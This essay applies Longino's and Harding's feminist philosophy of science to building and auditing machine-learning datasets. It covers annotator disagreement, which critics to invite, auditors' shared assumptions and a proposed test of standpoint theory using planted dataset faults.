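Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, describes several ways of telling harmful values from helpful ones. One group of philosophers, including Elizabeth Anderson, tests values by how they affect the evidence. In Anderson's view, a value helps research if it leads people to evidence that could count for or against any side, and harms it if it fixes the conclusion in advance. She argues that people who want to end sexual violence have good reason to want accurate figures, since they gain nothing by believing that it has already ended. Standpoint theorists also rely on evidence, but add that people often have to organise before they can collect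 it, because those in power may obstruct them.

This reply works well for annotators A and C, who disagree about the in-group word. A dataset maker can compare their positions without standing outside all points of view, by finding out how people use the word and react to it. The findings could count against C as easily as against A.

The reply works less well when people agree on the facts but disagree about what to do. Everyone may accept that friends use the word harmlessly and that some strangers find it upsetting, yet still disagree about whether a platform should remove it. Rolin reports that Miriam Solomon, who is broadly sympathetic to Anderson's approach, gives a related warning that evidence can show that a value is useful for research, but not that it is morally right.

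Pinnick (1994), in *Feminist Epistemology*, argues that no feminist theory of scientific knowledge escapes the familiar problems of relativism, including Harding's, which Pinnick treats as the best developed. Pinnick also objects that Harding reuses discredited ideas about underdetermination, the claim that data alone don't settle which theory to accept.

In her 1993 essay, Harding accepts that people in different positions believe different things but denies that their beliefs are equally good, two claims that critics tend to conflate. She adds that relativism is sometimes "the most that dominant groups can stand to grant" to their critics, since it lets both sides keep their views. That may be true of some people who endorse relativism, but it doesn't answer Pinnick, who thinks relativism is a fault.

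Harding's later position gives Pinnick's charge more support. In the 2015 chapter, she still denies that all claims are equally valid, but she allows that one could call her view "principled relativism". She says that deeply conflicting claims are inevitable and that each has impeccable evidence in the eyes of the person who holds it. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier comparison to a flat and a round earth. The 1993 version is more useful for dataset makers, because under it at least one of two conflicting labels may be wrong, which gives them a reason to find out which.

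### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher Helen Longino accepts underdetermination and builds a rival account of objectivity on it. Suppose researchers find that people with more of a certain hormone behave more aggressively. The finding supports the claim that the hormone causes aggression only if they assume that hormones drive such behaviour and aren't merely a result of it. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino calls such beliefs background assumptions. Researchers need them to connect data with a theory but usually leave them unstated. Social values can enter science through these assumptions even when researchers measure carefully.

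No rule can remove all background assumptions, so Longino asks how a community can bring them into the open. She makes objectivity a property of the community, which has more or less of it depending on how well it meets four conditions:

1. **Forums for criticism.** People can publish objections where others will see them, such as in journals, at conferences and in peer review.
2. **Response to criticism.** The community's beliefs change over time in response to objections. Critics also have to take account of the replies they receive.
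3. **Public standards.** Critics and defenders share some aims, methods, assumptions and ethical rules that they can appeal to. These standards are also open to criticism.
4. **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** Nobody's view prevails because of money, power or social position. The equality is "tempered" because people differ in what they know, so an expert's opinion can count for more on the expert's subject.

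Longino also defines when a claim is acceptable. The data available to a community must support the claim, given the community's reasoning and background assumptions. Those assumptions must have survived criticism from as many perspectives as the community can reach at the time, and the community must meet the conditions for effective criticism. A claim can therefore be acceptable at one time and not at another, even if the community meets those conditions both times.

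She admits that a community can meet all four conditions and still fail to notice a belief that all its members share. They may even become more confident in the belief because it has survived so much criticism, although that criticism was aimed at other things. She recommends criticism from other communities, but notes that the right community may be too far away in space or time. A belief that has also survived criticism from outside has a broader justification than one that has survived criticism only from inside.

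When a community discovers one of its background assumptions, Longino asks less of it than many critics of datasets do. Its members should become less sure of the assumption, but they needn't give it up just because they could have chosen another. They must drop it only if it conflicts with agreed data or with their other aims and beliefs. People who object to its effects have good reason to develop an alternative that fits the evidence equally well. This might mean building two or three datasets on different assumptions and comparing what models learn from each. Researchers could do the same with web filters.

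Philosophers have criticized the account. Rolin mentions Maya Goldenberg's objection that describing an ideal community does little to help researchers who work in a bad one. Bueter reports Kristen Intemann's objection that the gap between data and theory shows where values can enter, but does not show that a value is ever a good reason to prefer a theory.

### Which outsiders to invite

Longino and Harding both want criticism from outside, but they choose the critics differently. Longino wants a variety of perspectives because critics notice assumptions that clash with their own. Harding is more selective about which missing perspectives to include. In the 2015 chapter, she writes that research communities needn't invite white supremacists, neo-Nazis or male supremacists, because everyone already knows their assumptions and those assumptions have often shaped the standards that need correcting.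 She would still let researchers study such views, and she thinks a ban on research that starts from them is usually neither necessary nor desirable.

Harding's critics reply that this decides the political questions before the research begins. She gives them some support in *After Mr. Nowhere*, where she writes that strong objectivity "requires direction by social justice values and interests". If researchers choose critics for their commitment to social justice, those critics are unlikely to question the researchers' idea of it, and the method would then miss some of the shared values it is meant to expose.

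Harding's argument from familiarity is better than her critics allow, but it doesn't always favor the outsiders she expects, because which views are missing depends on what a particular community already believes. In the study behind Community Alignment, language models' answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, so the missing view was a more traditional or religious one. Harding could count some of the people who hold that view as outsiders, since she includes people from other cultures. But a prosperous religious conservative in Texas might notice the same gap, and few people would call that person oppressed. A dataset's makers therefore have to examine the dataset to find out which views are missing, because they can't always infer this from a general list of oppressed groups.

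Longino's openness to dissent has the opposite problem. She writes that communities must actively cultivate dissenting voices. In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks asks whether those voices include racist scientists, who could demand attention for the sake of objectivity if they are a minority in their field.

Many of Longino's defenders answer that racist scientists fail the second condition because they don't respond to criticism. Hicks finds this answer inadequate because working out whether a group has responded to decades of technical criticism takes specialist knowledge, and the group can dispute every step. The answer also gives the wrong reason, because people object to Nazi scientists mainly for being Nazis, and would still object if those scientists responded to criticism.

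A different defence relies on the fourth condition. Rolin argues that racists deny some people's intellectual authority because of who those people are, so a community committed to equality needn't tolerate racist ideology. Hicks points out that this depends on what equality means. If it means that everyone may compete under the same rules, it includes racists. If it means that people should relate to one another as equals, it excludes racism, but then the account is no longer neutral between political values. Hicks accepts this and openly chooses equality over neutrality. Hicks argues that the scientific community should demand stronger reasons before it funds or publishes research that supports racism, and that this demand should rise with the likely harm, but distinguishes this from a complete ban.

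Dataset makers face a small version of this problem with the annotators who held racist beliefs and rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. The makers can consider anyone's objections without letting everyone decide the labels. If one of these annotators notices that a guide defines "threat" in two different ways, the guide has a fault regardless of who noticed it. If the same annotator thinks a racist post is harmless, the makers can ask the people it targets. This policy still relies on the value judgment that harm to those people is important, but the makers can state that value in the guide.

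### Whether the critic must belong to the group

Harding denies that only members of an oppressed group can understand its situation, though some critics read her that way. She gives reasons besides the example of Hegel. In the 2015 chapter, she writes that social science would be impossible if each of us were the only expert on our own life, and that historians and therapists often show that people misunderstand their own lives. Oppressed groups also write books and bring lawsuits to get other people to see things differently. In the 1993 essay, Harding writes that "Female feminists are made, not born," and that men must produce feminist knowledge too. She names John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass among those who did.

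Membership still matters in Harding's account. She acknowledges that recruits to a movement won't be as sensitive to subtle discrimination as the people who started it. She quotes with approval the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who puts Black women at the centre of Black feminist thought but argues that it can't flourish without other groups. Bueter describes a similar role for "insider-outsiders" who have learned to move between two social worlds, such as a Black scientist in a mostly white laboratory. They know how the dominant group thinks and regularly get the chance to notice where its beliefs fail.

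Whether such people are needed to find a fault in a dataset depends on the fault. Three native speakers of African American English could tell that many texts assigned to the dialect weren't in it, which an engineer who had only read about the dialect might not have noticed. Anyone who knew enough chemistry could have questioned the answer about oganesson. Sap's team didn't rely on annotators' race to find that labels changed when annotators learned a tweet's likely dialect.

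Nobody can look up whether someone has achieved a standpoint. A recruitment website can filter people by ethnicity but not by how critically they have thought about it. Dataset makers who recruit by ethnicity may then expect each person to supply the group's opinion. The philosopher Susan Haack raised a similar worry about feminist philosophy in 1996. According to Bueter, Haack feared that talk of feminine ways of thinking would revive old stereotypes and discourage women from the "hard" sciences. Bueter replies that only a few feminists ever believed in a feminine style of thought, but calls the concern valid.

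Harding reduces the danger by starting from particular groups, such as mothers in American federal prisons, rather than from women in general. A dataset maker could likewise look for people whose posts a moderation system has repeatedly removed, whatever their ethnicity, because that shared experience bears directly on the labels.

### Auditors with assumptions of their own

Outsiders have shared beliefs too, so every audit may seem to need another. The debate over "man the hunter" is an example. Bueter recounts that in the 1970s some anthropologists challenged the theory that men had invented tools in order to hunt, and proposed that women had developed tools to gather, prepare and store food. The rival theory exposed how much the first relied on assumptions about men, but both depended on the idea that early humans divided work between the sexes roughly as people now expect. More recent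 finds of women buried with what appear to be hunting tools have cast doubt on that idea too. Even these finds need interpretation, because someone could argue that the women were hunters' wives.

Statisticians can use the overlap between two inspections to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose one auditor finds 10 faults in a dataset, another finds 8, and 4 faults are found by both. The second auditor found 4 of the first auditor's 10 faults, or 40%. If the second auditor's 8 faults are also 40% of all the faults, the total is about 20. Together the two auditors found 14, so about 6 remain.

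The estimate assumes that the auditors work independently and that each fault is equally easy to find. Suppose there are another 30 faults that neither auditor could have noticed, because both take the same things for granted. Their counts don't change, so the estimate is still 20 when the true number is 50. The method misses faults that come from shared assumptions, and its estimate will look most reassuring when the auditors have very similar training.

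Harding and Longino both accept that nobody can detect every shared assumption. Harding writes that researchers can never get fully outside their training or their time, but that even a little distance may be enough to show an issue in a new light. She applies this to her own theory by discussing the philosopher Uma Narayan's point that feminists in India face different problems, partly because positivism, the view of science that standpoint theory attacks, never dominated there as it did in the West. Harding concludes that other societies may need other methods. Longino treats all background assumptions as provisional.

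This answers the objection as long as nobody claims more than the procedures can deliver. Like a proofreader, they can miss some faults and still catch others. The regress becomes a problem when a company claims that an audit has made its dataset free of bias, because a list of the faults found cannot show that none remain.

### The demand for evidence

The most hostile critics ask whether standpoint theory works at all. Butterflies and Wheels' *Fundamental Epistemology* treats Harding's advice as the causal hypothesis that starting research from women's lives will produce more objective results. It finds no data that test this hypothesis and concludes that we should neither accept nor reject it. It argues that histories of successful feminist research don't count as a test, because they only describe what happened.

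The essay unfairly attributes to Harding the view that being a woman is enough to have a woman's standpoint, which she denies. But its main demand is reasonable, since Harding does promise better results. Haack makes a related point. In Bueter's summary, she argues that science already has standards and critics that correct its mistakes, so it didn't need feminism to overcome sexist ones.

Bueter replies that the many case studies are evidence, because several disciplines began to drop sexist assumptions at about the same time, during the women's movement of the 1970s, and this is unlikely to be a coincidence. That is probably right, but the movement brought both more women and new political ideas into science, so we can't tell from the timing which made the difference. Critics of Bueter could also point out that computer vision researchers corrected ImageNet's rule of one label per picture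 by themselves, although this took about ten years and the rule affected scores they cared about.

Researchers could test Harding's claim by planting assumptions in datasets. They might remove everyone without a fixed address from a set of medical records, or write a labelling guide that treats a regional expression as rude. They would give the datasets to three groups of auditors: engineers from the field, researchers from another discipline, and people who resemble those in the data and have spent time working through the subject together. All three groups would get the same pay, time and technical help. The researchers would count how many planted assumptions each group found, and how often each reported a problem that further evidence didn't support.

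The test's designers could plant only assumptions they had thought of, so it wouldn't cover the most deeply hidden ones. It would still show whether the third group finds things the others miss. If engineers did just as well with the same time and pay, that result would support Haack's side of the argument for faults of this kind.

### What Longino and Harding would ask of a dataset project

Feminist empiricism and standpoint theory have moved closer over the years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*. In *25 Years of Feminist Empiricism and Standpoint Theory*, Intemann (2010) finds that they still disagree about which kind of diversity improves research and what role political values may play, and she proposes merging them. A project to label abusive posts shows what each would add.

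Longino would want the makers to publish their guide and every annotator's answers, and to provide a place where anyone could dispute a label. They would have to reply to objections and record what they changed. They would also need a written standard for what "abusive" means and what the labels are for, so that critics could appeal to it. Annotator C's reading would have the same standing as A's until someone had checked it. Because everyone on the project might share a belief, the makers would send the dataset to people in other fields and countries before relying on it.

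Harding would start before there was a list of labels, by having the makers ask people who receive abuse, and people whose harmless posts get removed, what they want to know or change. If these people cared most about organised campaigns, the makers would have to collect threads instead of isolated posts. Harding would also have the makers study their own side, asking who pays for the dataset and why the client wants to remove posts rather than help the people who receive them. The answers would still need testing, since a group's question can rest on a mistake.

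Some of the cases favour Longino. The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam relied on her third condition, because FutureHouse and the exam's makers both accepted published research as a standard. Her second condition covers what went wrong after ImageNet's team cleaned up its categories. The criticism had a forum and led to a better dataset, but nearly all the models in a popular library still used older versions. Her preference for variety also fits the gap in the chatbots' answers, because the missing views didn't belong only to oppressed people.

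The face-labelling project in Sofia supports Harding's position over Longino's. Longino's fourth condition protects equality among members of a scientific community, and the refugees who labelled the faces weren't members of one. Her requirement for outside criticism could include them, but it doesn't require starting with the people who do the labelling. In her 1993 essay, Harding objects that under ordinary methods it is a matter of luck whether anyone challenges a belief that a whole field holds. ImageNet's category "debtor" is an example, because engineers had no reason to examine it, while someone whom a model had labelled a debtor would have had one immediately.

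Governments have faced a similar choice about biotechnology research. Harding describes a comparison by Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and policy. In Germany, researchers try to include every group the work might affect, starting with the first design. In England, people rely more on experienced scientists of good character, and in the United States on numerical estimates of risk, which stand up well in court. Most dataset projects resemble the American approach, but use agreement scores instead of risk estimates. A project that followed the German approach would have to pay people for their advice before there was anything to label, and give them the power to reject the task.
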